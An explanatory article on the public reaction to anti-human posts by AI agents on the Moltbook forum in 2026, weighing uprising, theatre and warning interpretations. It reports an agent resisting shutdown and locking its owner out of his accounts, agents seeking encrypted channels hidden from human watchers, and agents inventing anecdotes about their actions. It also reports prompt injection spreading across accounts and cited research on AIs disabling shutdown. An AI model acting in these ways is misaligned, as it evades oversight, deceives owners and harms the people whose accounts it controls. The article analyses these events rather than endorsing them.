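# Media and public reaction to AI agents' anti-human posts on Moltbook

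## What Moltbook was and which posts caused alarm

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum that people may read but where only AI agents are meant to post. These agents are programs that run on a language model and can take actions, such as posting or sending email, on an owner's behalf. The American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the site on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Within three days of the launch, several accounts had posted calls for the end of humanity. Screenshots spread on X and reached the world's press within days, and people disagreed about what they showed. Much of that disagreement arose because the same text could reach the site by several routes.

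Schlicht, who runs the company Octane AI, already had an agent. NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026) quotes his explanation on X that he wanted it to do more than answer email, and that the site would let agents spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind." He named the agent Clawd Clawderberg and assigned it to set up and run the forum. "I have no idea what he's doing," Schlicht told NBC News. Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it's worrying experts* (2026) also includes the remark.

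Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released about two months earlier. He first called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot, which gave the forum its name. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer and connects to everyday accounts. DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026) mentions owners who had it manage their calendars and answer their WhatsApp messages. It gains new abilities, including access to Moltbook, through "skills". The programmer Willison (2026) describes these in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* as zip files of written instructions with optional scripts.

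### How an agent joins and posts

To register an agent, its owner sends it a single message telling it to read the file skill.md on the Moltbook site and follow it. A copy of the file is on the *Moltbook* page of ClawHub, the public library where OpenClaw users share skills. The agent then sends the site a registration command with a name and a short description, and the site returns an API key, a claim link and a verification code. An API lets programs send commands to a site, and the key is a secret string that identifies the account. Anyone who holds the key can post as that account. The agent passes the claim link to its owner, the owner posts a verification tweet, and the site activates the agent. According to the file, this step guarantees "One bot per X account" and human accountability. The tweet establishes that someone with an X account has vouched for the agent, but not who writes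 any particular post.

Each post is then sent as a command containing the key, a title, the text and the name of a topic community, or "submolt". The site has no visible "post" button for people. When the alarming posts appeared, it also had no test of whether the sender was a program. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the site's changing rules, says a maths puzzle for new posts was introduced around 25 February, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that a person can pass the site's puzzle check by hand or with a language model.

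An agent can also post without a fresh request from its owner, through OpenClaw's heartbeat feature. At set intervals, the software wakes the agent to work through a list of recurring tasks, and skill.md instructs the agent to add Moltbook to that list, "every 4+ hours". At each check, the agent downloads a second instruction file from the site and follows it. It reads the feed, may post or comment, and then goes dormant until the next check. According to *Form Without Function*, Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February, so the posts that caused the first alarm date from the four-hour period. Willison warned that whoever controlled the site, or broke into it, could send new instructions to every agent that checked in.

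An agent can also act outside its heartbeat schedule. Under the heading "Your Human Can Ask Anytime", skill.md lists sample requests from owners, with the advice "if they ask, do it!" The file also limits agents to one post per half hour and 50 comments a day, but Ning Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that in practice nothing stopped a single operator from posting thousands of times a minute.

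### The claimed number of agents

The membership figures in the press came from the counter on Moltbook's homepage. A screenshot published by Willison showed 32,912 agents on 30 January. *Risk Assessment Report* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) recorded 1,489,468 a day later, about 45 times as many. NPR gave the site's figure as more than 1.6 million on 4 February, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave it as over 2.6 million on 12 February. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) includes a homepage image from later that month showing more than 2.8 million.

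These are registered accounts, most of which never posted. Ning Li collected every public post up to 10 February and some of the comments, and found that 55,932 accounts had written them. The security firm Wiz traced the 1.5 million agents of the first days to about 17,000 human owners. By 6 June, the homepage listed 206,839 of 2,895,874 agents, or about 7%, as "human-verified".

### How an owner can shape a post

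The least direct way is to write the agent's personality. OpenClaw keeps it in a text file, SOUL.md, which sets tone, interests and boundaries. Other files cover memory and recurring tasks. Owners can ask for a calm agent or an aggressive one, and some asked for a stock character. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), a long tour of the forum by the blogger Scott Alexander, mentions an agent called Captain Clawd that posted in pirate talk. A personality can also form without anyone planning it. Alexander's earlier post, Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, describes an agent whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times. On the forum, it answered other agents' musings about identity with points of Islamic law. Alexander thought its daily work had put it in that frame of mind.

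An owner can also supply a topic or an aim and leave the wording to the agent. Michael Riegler, one of the Simula researchers, gave Science News Explores the example of an owner who orders "Go there and make a church". The agent does so, and to an outsider it looks as if an AI has founded a religion. Alexander searched X for owners who had disclosed their prompts and found four cases. Most were variations on "go viral" or "be crazy", and one owner had asked for "something provocative". Alexander acknowledged that this was a small sample, and owners who gave more specific orders may have been less inclined to publish them. Moltbook's own instructions also included suggestions for posts. Ning Li quotes one, "start a discussion about AI/agent life", so an agent that wrote about its own existence may have been following the instructions. He matched 2.46% of posts to suggestions of this kind.

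Researchers whose work The Decoder reported observed that anyone who runs OpenClaw can even order an agent to publish an exact text, and can automate and schedule that order. Dictated posts can therefore appear at regular intervals, as heartbeat posts do.

Finally, a person can post without using a language model. The posting commands are public in skill.md, and an owner who has registered an agent holds its key. With that key, the owner can run the command themselves and post their own words under the agent's name.

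In practice these methods overlap. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) interviewed owners and put a standard set of questions to their agents; one agent said its posts represented "something we built together". Alexander imagined instructions ranging from "Post about whatever you want" to text for the agent to copy word for word. He argued that people could not be dictating the whole forum, because comments arrived too quickly. But he added that "any particularly interesting post might be human-initiated". This caveat applies to the posts that made the news, which were the interesting ones.

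A post's provenance is whether it came from an agent acting on its own schedule, an agent following its owner's orders about what to say, or a person posing as an agent. Owner's orders include setting a topic and dictating the text, and a person who posts directly through the API is posing as an agent. Personality is harder to classify. If an owner writes a villain into SOUL.md and then leaves the agent alone, the agent posts threats on its own schedule, but a person chose its character. Visitors to the forum could not tell these cases apart because the posts looked the same.

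### The purge manifesto

The best known of the alarming posts is "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", by an account named "evil". Riegler and Gautam quote its opening lines: "Humans are a failure. Humans are made of rot and greed." The account then complains that people used machines as slaves, declares "We are not tools. We are the new gods," and promises to end "the age of humans".

The body of the post has four articles: "The Human Plague", "Shatter The Cage", "The Final Deletion" and "The World of Steel". nextpit (2026), a technology site whose writer read the post in full, described it as a four-step plan for "total human extinction". The post gives environmental destruction, human greed and human weakness as reasons, and describes a hoped-for future of steel and code.

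On 31 January, X user @Awk20000 posted a screenshot, listed the four articles and remarked that some of Moltbook's top posts that day were "rather ominous". The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* (2026), an early news report from Pakistan, quoted the manifesto and embedded the tweet. It also reported that the manifesto had started little discussion on Moltbook itself, despite receiving tens of thousands of upvotes. One agent replied that the text was "giving edgy teenage energy" and added, in capitals, that humans had created them. nextpit found a few replies in agreement, but most were dismissive or incoherent. It also considered it quite possible that a human had prompted the post, since somebody had named the account "evil".

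Besides the manifesto, Riegler and Gautam listed three posts as popular anti-human content. The account that posted the manifesto also posted "The Silicon Zoo: Breaking The Glass". Shellraiser, an account that had proclaimed itself king of the forum, posted "A Message from Shellraiser", and an account named Shipyard posted "We Did Not Come Here to Obey". Shellraiser and Shipyard shared their names with cryptocurrency tokens on sale at the time, and Alexander was sure that a person had orchestrated the whole Shellraiser campaign. Some anti-human text was spam. Ning Li found 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", a reference to the forum's points system, under the slogan "No more humans". The vocabulary could also mislead, as in "The Efficiency Purge", a post that predicted the end of 94% of agents, not people.

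Anti-human posts made up a very small part of the forum. Using a keyword count, Li found that the first appeared in the early hours of 30 January and that they made up 0.43% of posts before a security breach took the site offline. Of 19,802 posts from the first days, Riegler and Gautam rated two thirds positive in tone and 14.3% negative. When Alexander looked on 30 January, the most popular post was an account of a routine coding job.

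### Milder posts that drew attention

Much of what people shared was gentler than the manifesto. In a submolt called "blesstheirhearts", agents posted affectionate complaints about their owners. Posts in another, "agentlegaladvice", seemed to set the agent against its user. Some posts made jokes at people's expense. PauseAI's *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment* quotes a thread, billed as a "Machine-Only Comedy Night", that invited agents to "Roast the meat sacks". NPR quoted a sharper one-liner: "Your human might shut you down tomorrow. Are you backed up?"

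Calls for private channels worried people more. An agent named Eudaemon_0, one of the forum's best-known accounts, campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, safe from "humans watching the feed". Other posts proposed a new language that people could not understand. Alexander found Eudaemon_0's campaign less sinister once he learned that the agent's owner had built the messaging app it recommended. He read the episode as excessive loyalty to the owner, perhaps with some direct puppeteering. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* similarly concluded that several widely shared posts about private communication appeared to be promoting commercial services.

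Fortune (2026) reported that the philosophical musings and Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion with five tenets and its own scripture, also caused alarm. One agent proposed a strike in which agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours on 1 March, and two others offered to join.

### Three views of the posts

People who held the uprising view took the posts at face value, as an early sign of machines turning on people. The *New York Times* described them in a passage that Willison reposted. On the theatre view, the posts came from human prompting and the imitation of science fiction, and Tech Brew (2026) wrote that any version of Moltbook "would probably include a scary destroy-all-humans manifesto". On the warning view, the posts prove little about hostility, but agents are dangerous for other reasons, such as the private data and accounts owners give them.

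## The view that the posts were an early sign of machines turning on people

Few well-known people said that a machine revolt had begun. Those who saw the posts as an early sign of one mostly made a weaker claim, that Moltbook looked like the start of something people might not be able to stop. Many of them were reacting on X to particular screenshots, and several remarks that the press reported as alarm had nothing to do with the purge manifesto.

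### Who was alarmed, and by which posts

Bryan Johnson, a tech investor best known for his attempts to stop ageing, shared a screenshot of the manifesto and called it "terrifying", according to Landymore's *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans*.

Elon Musk was responding to posts about agents' secrecy, not threats. On 30 January, an X user shared screenshots of agents proposing an "agent-only language" and added, "We're COOKED." The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman replied "This is frightening" and asked Musk for his opinion. Musk replied "Concerning", as The Daily Wire's *No Humans Allowed* recounts.

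Musk's better-known line came a day later, when he replied to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, "Just the very early stages of the singularity." He had already answered "Yeah" when the investor Bill Lee wrote that "we're in the singularity". The word usually means the point at which AI outgrows human intelligence and control and begins to improve itself. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses it for a merger of human and artificial intelligence, which he expects by 2045. Musk did not define it, and in his next sentence he noted that humanity uses far less than a billionth of the Sun's power. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, called this an "ominous take", but Musk's reply did not mention hostile agents.

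Alex Reibman thought the agents were starting to show "anti-human behavior" now that they had a social network. Reibman wrote in a post that also giving them their own computers would result in "a micro doomsday machine", and ended by advising readers to "cook the clawdbots before they cook you". The post had 20 million views when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in *Welcome to Moltbook* (2026).

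The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat made a more considered version of this argument on X. He observed that stories of AI doom tend to involve a single god-like intelligence working methodically towards our destruction, but Moltbook suggested to him that a group of AIs with only moderate abilities could "self-radicalize toward an attempted Skynet collaboration". Skynet is the AI in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and decides to exterminate humanity. On Douthat's account, no agent has to be brilliant or start out hostile. The agents could push one another towards extremes, as people sometimes do in online groups. In a column, he urged sceptics to spend time on the forum, where agents "strategize about concealment from humans". deBoer quoted the passage in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?* to rebut it.

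Even posts that contained no threat frightened some people. In his tour of the forum, Scott Alexander wrote at length about agents that mused about their memories and their duties to their owners. A commenter called Deiseach responded that if the agents were approaching selfhood, people should "kill them now". Another, GKC, had regarded AI as "a potential threat worth monitoring" and now asked, "dear God, what have we done?" GKC argued that agents that reflect on themselves and complain unprompted are dangerous because they resemble us. Alexander was surprised that "cute and relatable" behaviour had frightened someone sceptical of AI safety.

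### Excitement without fear of hostility

Schlicht, Moltbook's founder, sounded delighted. "We are watching something new," he said in the first days, according to *Wharton professor warns Moltbook creates shared fictional contexts for AI* (Çıtak, 2026). In a podcast interview on 2 February, he predicted that bots would lead a "parallel life" in which they work for people but "vent with each other". He expected the result to entertain both bots and humans. *There's a new 'Reddit for AIs', with no humans allowed* (Baxter) reports that he joked that he was in a bunker, locking everybody out, and then said that AI had at last become funny.

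Others described harmless events in the language of AI takeover. Itamar Golan wrote that "we might already live in the singularity" after an agent set up a community for reporting the site's bugs. In *Import AI 443* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the new internet to walking into a conversation and not knowing what anyone is talking about.

Early reports mixed fascination with unease. Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) described the tech world as "agog" and "creeped out". It quoted the content creator Alex Finn, who said it was "straight out of a scifi horror movie" when his agent acquired a phone service and called him. Axios also reported that MOLT, a cryptocurrency token launched alongside the forum, had risen by more than 1,800% in 24 hours. Some people promoting Moltbook may therefore have had money at stake.

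### The argument from hostile talk to hostile action

The argument behind the alarm can be taken more seriously than any one screenshot. AI agents were talking to one another at scale on Moltbook, where hostile themes appeared and other accounts upvoted them. Agents can also act, and talk can precede action, so the argument is that hostile talk among them is a reason to expect hostile acts. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, made a careful version of this case in his *Guardian* article *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* (2026).

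Agents can act, regardless of who wrote the posts. Krueger says they can send messages, handle documents and complete purchases. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026) writes in *The First AI Social Network Is a Warning Shot* that the bots "don't just talk. They build, shop and email." One X user correctly objected that agents have only the tools we give them, but owners were giving them a lot of access, including to the owners' inboxes.

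The claim about conversation at scale holds only if programs wrote most of the posts, though it does not depend on any particular post. In early February, Kantrowitz reported totals of more than 250,000 posts and 9 million comments. Mowshowitz believed that most of the activity was real. He also passed on an observation that a third of the messages were duplicates, and noted that most of the agents were copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.5. How much conversation took place is less certain. The Week's *Moltbook: The AI-only social network* cites Leif Weatherby, writing in the *New York Times*, for the finding that over 90% of posts got no response. Kantrowitz's totals average about 36 comments per post, so both figures can be right only if a small share of posts attracted nearly all the comments.

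Hostile themes certainly appeared, whoever wrote them, but it is harder to establish what they show about agents. Krueger accepts that the account "evil" is probably someone's idea of a sick joke, and compares it to ChaosGPT, an agent that someone set up in 2023 with orders to destroy humanity. But he adds that "the upvotes and sympathetic comments are presumably coming from other AIs". On this reading, the worrying part is that so many agents liked the manifesto, even if a person wrote it. This is the best reply to anyone who dismisses the post because a human was behind it.

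This view still depends on agents having cast the votes, and there is reason to doubt that the totals meant much. The person who ran the bot behind another popular post, "The Sufficiently Advanced AGI and the Mentality of Gods", commented on the website of Clark's newsletter, Import AI. The owner said that the bot had "very little conception of Moltbook as a platform" and that a script made it post periodically. The owner attributed the post's many upvotes to the site being "hilariously poorly engineered", and suspected the same of the other top posts. The written replies to the purge manifesto, which nextpit found mostly dismissive, are better evidence than the votes.

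Comment counts have a similar weakness, because a comment may be hostile to the post, or spam. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, listed the forum's top posts at the time. "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" had 3,676 comments, while a discussion of agents leaking their credentials had 100. Baxter describes three "liberation" manifestos that appeared on 3 February, each in a different language, one of which used the phrase "breaking free from human chains". An agent called CrabbyPatty compared them, in a post whose authorship was also uncertain, and concluded that someone was probably running the same prompt injection on several accounts. A prompt injection is text planted where a language model will read it and obey it as an instruction.

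The argument's most important step, from talk to action, has the least direct support. Krueger points to research in which AI systems misrepresented their goals, tried to copy themselves or disabled shutdown mechanisms. He notes that agents on Moltbook often discussed their unease about being shut down. He also argues that systems that seem safe when tested alone may behave dangerously among other agents, because groups keep producing ideas that no tester could have anticipated. Kantrowitz adds that forums of this kind tend to reward "anger, outrage, and shock value".

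A threat is evidence of what an agent is inclined to do only if the agent wrote it without being told to. If a person dictated it, it shows only that person's inclinations. But a threat could also lead other agents to act, even if a person wrote it. An agent that can send email or move money could read the threat and do what it suggests. Elia Zaitsev, the chief technology officer of the security firm CrowdStrike, told Kantrowitz that a single "poisoned prompt" can spread across a swarm of agents in seconds.

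Krueger, Kantrowitz and PauseAI did not identify any agent that had acted on the purge manifesto. Krueger's example of an agent doing damage involved Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who had to run to her computer when her OpenClaw agent started deleting her inbox. He did not suggest that the agent acted out of hostility.

The closest case to an agent combining hostile words with hostile acts was a story about an agent named "sam_altman", which the AI safety advocate Kat Woods told and Mowshowitz reproduced. Its owner had reportedly given it the goal "save the environment". It flooded Moltbook with long comments urging other agents to save water by being brief. When the owner tried to stop it, he was locked out of his accounts. A post under the agent's name described the risk of deactivation as "unacceptable" and included a command to him: "Do not resist." A friend eventually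 unplugged the small computer it ran on.

Woods asked the owner whether the episode was a hoax and had not heard back when she wrote about it. She thought it looked real and concluded that AI development should pause. Mowshowitz guessed that someone had engineered it as a joke and then lost control of it. PauseAI, which drew on Mowshowitz's article, told its readers that "AIs have already locked humans out of their accounts" and did not mention the doubts about the story.

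Defenders of the uprising view can also reply that an agent merely playing a rebel can do real harm if it has real tools. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued that for many questions it does not matter whether AIs really have wants and goals, provided they act as if they do. Mowshowitz thought that the more widely a post spread, the more likely it was to be fake in some sense, but also that most of the viral incidents closely resembled things people had seen AI systems do elsewhere. These points are reasonable, but they rest on evidence from outside Moltbook, and the manifesto adds little to it.

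These writers' conclusions were also milder than the screenshots. Krueger called Moltbook one of a series of warning signs that rogue AI "could be en route", and asked for enforceable international limits on AI capabilities. PauseAI concluded, "This isn't the apocalypse but it is a step closer". A commenter on its article insisted that nobody should think PauseAI considered the event itself very dangerous, and described the harms as "mundane" at most.

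### How screenshots, films and jokes spread the alarm

Most people saw the posts as screenshots on X, without the surrounding threads. Schlicht had planned for something like this. In the podcast interview, he compared the forum to the reality show *Survivor*, with bots on a massive island, and said his job was to place the cameras so that people could find interesting moments and "distribute that on the human social networks".

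A screenshot of a single post leaves out the replies, the account's history and the owner. For example, a post on X in the name of Eudaemon_0, an agent that campaigned for encryption, complained that the agent's meaning "keeps getting lost in the screenshots". According to the post, the agent's owner could read everything it wrote, including encrypted messages, and the encryption was meant to keep out third parties. Readers who had seen only the sentence about messages that "not even the humans" could read would not have known this. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) shows how much a handful of such screenshots drove the panic, and reports that one of the posts may never have existed.

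The text of a podcast announcement could have the same effect. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Inside the New Social Media Platform for AI Agents* (2026) quoted four sentences from the purge manifesto as "one sample post" but omitted the account name, which might have made readers suspicious.

People sometimes read hostility into the posts they shared. A host of the Limitless Podcast described a post written in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later, which an observer had decoded with ChatGPT. The message, as the host read it out, called on agents to "coordinate the upgrade together" by sharing infrastructure, requests for resources and mutual aid. It did not mention people, but the host summed it up as agents levelling themselves up "against humans", and said of posts like it that "they're just trying to take us down". Kahn (2026), in *In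 Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, recalls a similar earlier scare over bots that were supposedly building a "secret language".

People fitted the posts into a story they already knew from films. Brigitte Nerlich, a linguist who studies the metaphors people use for science, collected examples in *Moltbook: Snapshots of a metaphorical firework* (2026). She found that Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, was the most common reference, followed by the television series *Black Mirror* and *Accelerando*, a Charles Stross novel that features uploaded lobsters. She also found references to *Frankenstein*, *Blade Runner* and HAL, the disobedient computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

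Calling the manifesto a "Skynet moment" implied that the machines would go from talking to attacking people. Some people thought of a *Black Mirror* episode in which a developer helps a digital species overtake humanity. That danger is less military and closer to the worry about owners who hand their accounts to agents.

Nerlich's survey is a personal selection, as she makes clear by calling it a set of "snapshots". After noticing the first parodies and metaphors, she asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to find more instances "like this" and sifted the results herself. Such a search favours whatever the searcher has already noticed. Her examples show that people made these comparisons, but her ranking of them is an impression, not a count. She also credits "multiple sources" with a phrase about the "toddler version" of an AI takeover, but the words come from one post by Karpathy, who said in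 it that he did not really know that a coordinated Skynet was emerging.

People joked about Moltbook as well as fearing it. Nerlich noticed that parodies appeared at almost the same time as fascination and security concerns. People on Bluesky remarked that a site where AIs talk only to each other had existed for years and was called LinkedIn. In one popular joke, a programmer tells a language model to pretend to be alive and is horrified when it says it is. A user of the forum LessWrong made a "Cringe Bingo Card" of the agents' favourite themes. When agents complained about unpaid labour, the statistician Nate Silver wrote that it would be funny if agents turned out to be "like the French" and saved us from the singularity that way.

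Some jokes did not ease the alarm because they spread as news. One X account announced that a Moltbook agent had sued a person in North Carolina for $100 over unpaid labour and emotional distress. Prediction market odds of such a lawsuit by the end of February stood at 64% while Mowshowitz was writing. Another viral post described a test to keep people off the forum that required users to click 10,000 times in less than a second. Nerlich lists it as a fake and Mowshowitz filed it under lighter reading, but PauseAI cited "the exclusion of humans from the site enforced through an AI captcha" among the signs of a milestone. That claim most likely came from the joke, since Moltbook did not yet have such a test.

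## The view that human prompting and science fiction explain the posts

Within about a week of the first alarming screenshots, several large publications had concluded that Moltbook was a performance. In *Moltbook was peak AI theater*, published in MIT Technology Review on 6 February, Heaven (2026) wrote that the forum revealed more about "our own current mania for AI" than about the future of agents.

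Writers who saw the posts as theatre gave three explanations, often in the same article. The first was that people wrote the hostile posts themselves or told agents to write them. The second was that the language models behind the agents were imitating robot stories and Reddit conversations they had been trained on. The third was that readers saw intentions in text that had none behind it.

Prompting, imitation of science fiction and projection can all play a part in the reaction to one post. An owner might name an agent "evil" and tell it to be outrageous, the model might draw on science fiction for the speech, and someone who sees the screenshot might take it for a plan. But the three explanations lead to different predictions. If prompting explains the hostile posts, a forum that really kept people out would have very few of them. If imitation explains them, agents left alone would keep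 producing them, on Moltbook and elsewhere. If projection explains the alarm, people would also be frightened by bots that had threatened nobody.

### People behind the agents

Heaven claimed that people posing as bots had written many of the viral comments, and that even the posts bots did write were "more puppetry than autonomy". The security expert Schneier (2026) quoted this passage with approval in *On Moltbook*.

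The evidence for the narrower claim is good where someone traced a particular post. Harlan Stewart works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, so he had no reason to play down the danger. He looked into three of the most widely shared screenshots about private communication. Brown recounts that two led back to people marketing messaging apps for AIs, and that the post in the third may not have existed. Stewart told Fortune that Moltbook's content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between.

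A commercial motive fits the posts about secrecy better than the purge manifesto, which did not obviously promote a product. The most direct evidence that humans were behind hostile posts comes from the Network Contagion Research Institute, which tracks misinformation. It traced some of these posts to human users, according to a Washington Post article that Slashdot's *Moltbook, Reddit, and The Great AI-Bot Uprising That Wasn't* quotes at length. The Post said sceptics now saw the screenshots as "just human puppeteers putting on an AI-powered show". That view goes further than the institute's finding, which covered only some of the posts.

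A Tech Brew writer thought the unusually large number of identically worded messages looked like coordinated spam or human nudging. Long word-for-word matches suggest a script, but short ones are weaker evidence because copies of the same model often give similar answers to the same instruction.

Heaven's broader claim, that humans direct the agents, is harder to assess. He quoted Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agents for businesses, who said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction" at any stage from set-up to publishing. The Economist's *A social network for AI agents is full of introspection—and threats* (2026) also played down the alarm, but gave the opposite account of how agents post, saying that once an owner has sent an agent to Moltbook, "what happens is up to the bots."

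The Economist is closer to the truth about individual posts, because an agent on its heartbeat schedule can post without a new request. ArtReview's *AI Is Nothing Without Its Theatre* makes the same mistake as Greyling when it takes the discovery of about 17,000 human operators as confirmation that everything on the site was prompted. The number of operators does not show what they told their agents to write.

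A weaker version of the puppetry claim holds. A person had put each agent on the forum and chosen its model, and could also shape its personality. This refutes the idea that machines had organised themselves, but it doesn't establish whether the words "total purge" came from a person or a model.

### Robot stories and Reddit talk

Imitation explains what an agent might write without instructions from a human. A language model learns by predicting what comes next in human writing, and when it runs, it plausibly continues the text it is given. On a site that looks like Reddit and is presented as a place for AIs, a plausible continuation reads partly like Reddit posts and partly like fiction about AIs. The journalist Max Read, whom Brown quotes, called the result a "collectively authored auto-written science fiction story". He said the prompt was to imagine that a group of AIs had their own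 Reddit.

Simon Willison made this argument in a *New York Times* article by Cade Metz. "Most of it is complete slop," he said. He said that one bot wonders whether it is conscious, others reply, and they "play out science fiction scenarios" from their training data. Willison writes in *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed* that Metz had planned to describe him as "intrigued" by these exchanges, but he asked for "entertained" because he had seen bots do this in earlier projects.

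Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, wrote the most developed version of this view, also for the *Times*. Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's *The Bots Are Plotting a Revolution, and It’s All Very Cringe* (2026), an entry on a university course blog, quotes his central claim that AI social media is better understood as "a form of science fiction and storytelling" than as evidence of collective planning. In DT Next's *Digital behaviour*, an edited reprint of his piece, he matches the posts to familiar genres of online writing, such as the manifesto, the do-it-yourself tip and the confession.

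Weatherby's main example was a popular post, since deleted, in which an agent said it had spent $1,100 of its owner's money on computing in a day without knowing why. He observed that nobody knew whether this had happened, though readers could take the post as a warning about giving bots access to money. The post follows the pattern of Reddit stories that begin with "I messed up", and Moltbook's instructions told agents to post but didn't tell them to be truthful. Brown found an owner who similarly complained that his agent had described a conversation the two of them never had. The owner guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on the site were invented. If agents were making up what they had done, their statements about what they would do next also deserve little trust.

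The Economist wrote more cautiously that the impression of sentience "may have a humdrum explanation", because the agents' training data contains so many social media conversations. It also cited David Holtz of Columbia University, who found "identity-related" language in 68% of posts from the first three and a half days. That figure does not measure hostility. The article's example is an agent called Dominus, which wrote that it could not tell whether it was experiencing things or simulating experience.

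Some of the best support for imitation comes from bots that behaved the same way without being told to. Platformer reports that Scott Alexander's own agent wrote posts much like the rest when he connected it to Moltbook. Claude, the model behind many of the agents, also has a documented tendency to drift into talk about consciousness when it converses with copies of itself. In a 2024 project called Act I, the pseudonymous researcher janus and others put chatbots and people in a shared conversation. At one point the bots tried to stage a revolution, then backed out and tried to cover up the evidence. A forum without human interference would therefore probably still have produced some rebellious talk, which counts against prompting as a complete explanation.

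Prompting and imitation can also reinforce each other. Once a post about robot consciousness appears, every agent that reads it treats it as part of the text to continue, and more such posts follow. One owner's instruction could therefore influence many agents whose owners had given none. The economist Tyler Cowen described the agents as caught in "self-reinforcing loops". In the column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *My Free Press column on Moltbook* (2026), he predicted that, given time, bots will say "virtually everything", including conspiracy talk, unpleasant politics and plans for love-ins.

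Cowen's prediction also shows a weakness in this explanation. Human writing contains murderous robots, loyal robots and people who mock manifestos, so imitation accounts equally well for the purge manifesto and the reply that it gave off "edgy teenage energy". Imitation explains why an anti-human post was likely to appear somewhere on the forum, but not why a particular agent wrote one.

### Intentions that readers supplied

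In *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*, Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) attribute the posts' apparent intelligence mainly to readers. They argue that chatbots write "I" and "my" because they learned from conversations, and that a bot that receives Reddit-like text will return Reddit-like text. They were surprised by how many people mistook "what is at best interactive fiction" for a sign of intelligence or autonomy. They suggest that emergent properties, meaning properties that a system's parts and workings cannot explain, may be "in the eye of the beholder", and that the conversations seemed to have them because readers believed they did.

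They compare this with earlier research in which AI systems seemed to show emergence only because of the metric the researchers chose. The comparison is loose, because a researcher can recalculate a score with another metric, but there is no agreed way to correct for a reader's expectations.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called Moltbook a "mirage", according to Weeks in *The Moltbook mirage*. Tech Brew compared it to seeing faces in clouds. Platformer called it a Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots, because sceptics and enthusiasts each found what they already believed.

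ArtReview asked who gains from the illusion and argued that the AI industry prefers to advertise qualities such as intelligence and sentience, which are "easy to mimic, and hard to verify". Edward Ongweso Jr., a critic of the industry, similarly told the Washington Post that the public's fascination with sentient machines can help companies sell a future built around their technology. ArtReview also cited the scholar Bogna Konior, who holds that true intelligence hides itself, and asked what is intelligent about publicly announcing a plan for secret channels. This is a fair objection to the idea of a competent conspiracy, but it does not address Ross Douthat's worry that agents of moderate ability might push one another to extremes, which they could do without being discreet.

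Projection cannot fully explain the reaction to the manifesto, because the text did call for human extinction. Readers may, however, have imagined that the author meant it. A better test of projection is a case in which bots alarmed the public without making any threat, such as one the press had covered nine years earlier.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

In June 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology published *Deal or No Deal?*, an experiment in which pairs of chatbots exchanged messages to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and a pair that failed to agree scored nothing.

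The researchers trained the bots in two stages. They began by having the bots imitate 5,808 negotiations between people they had paid to haggle online. The bots then wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They also copied heavily. When two of them negotiated with each other, 76% of their messages were already in the training data.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn higher scores. The score was the value of the items a bot obtained. When both bots learned this way, their messages drifted from ordinary English. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces an exchange in which one bot repeats variations on "balls have zero to me to me to me" and the other answers "i can i i everything else".

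This happened because "there was no reward to sticking to English language," Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, told the design site Co.Design. He said a bot might repeat a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that bots sometimes still reached deals this way.

The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one bot fixed at its imitation stage and let only the other learn. After every four rounds of reinforcement learning, they gave the learning bot a round of training on human dialogue. Their paper and Facebook's 14 June announcement both give the drift from human language as the reason for these measures.

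For six weeks the story caused little fuss. The Atlantic covered the strange language on 20 June, and a linguist it consulted wrote on Language Log that he would bet a substantial sum that the bots' system would have no direct descendants in ten years. On 14 July, Co.Design asked in a headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they cannot understand, and reported that Facebook had chosen to make its bots use plain English. A day later, Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. He then argued about it publicly with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive.

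Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) traces how the story spread. On 29 July, the website Inquisitr published the bots' dialogue from Co.Design alongside a comparison to Skynet. Tech Times followed on 30 July, the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and many Indian outlets took the story from IANS. IANS also wrongly reported that the experiment came just after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg.

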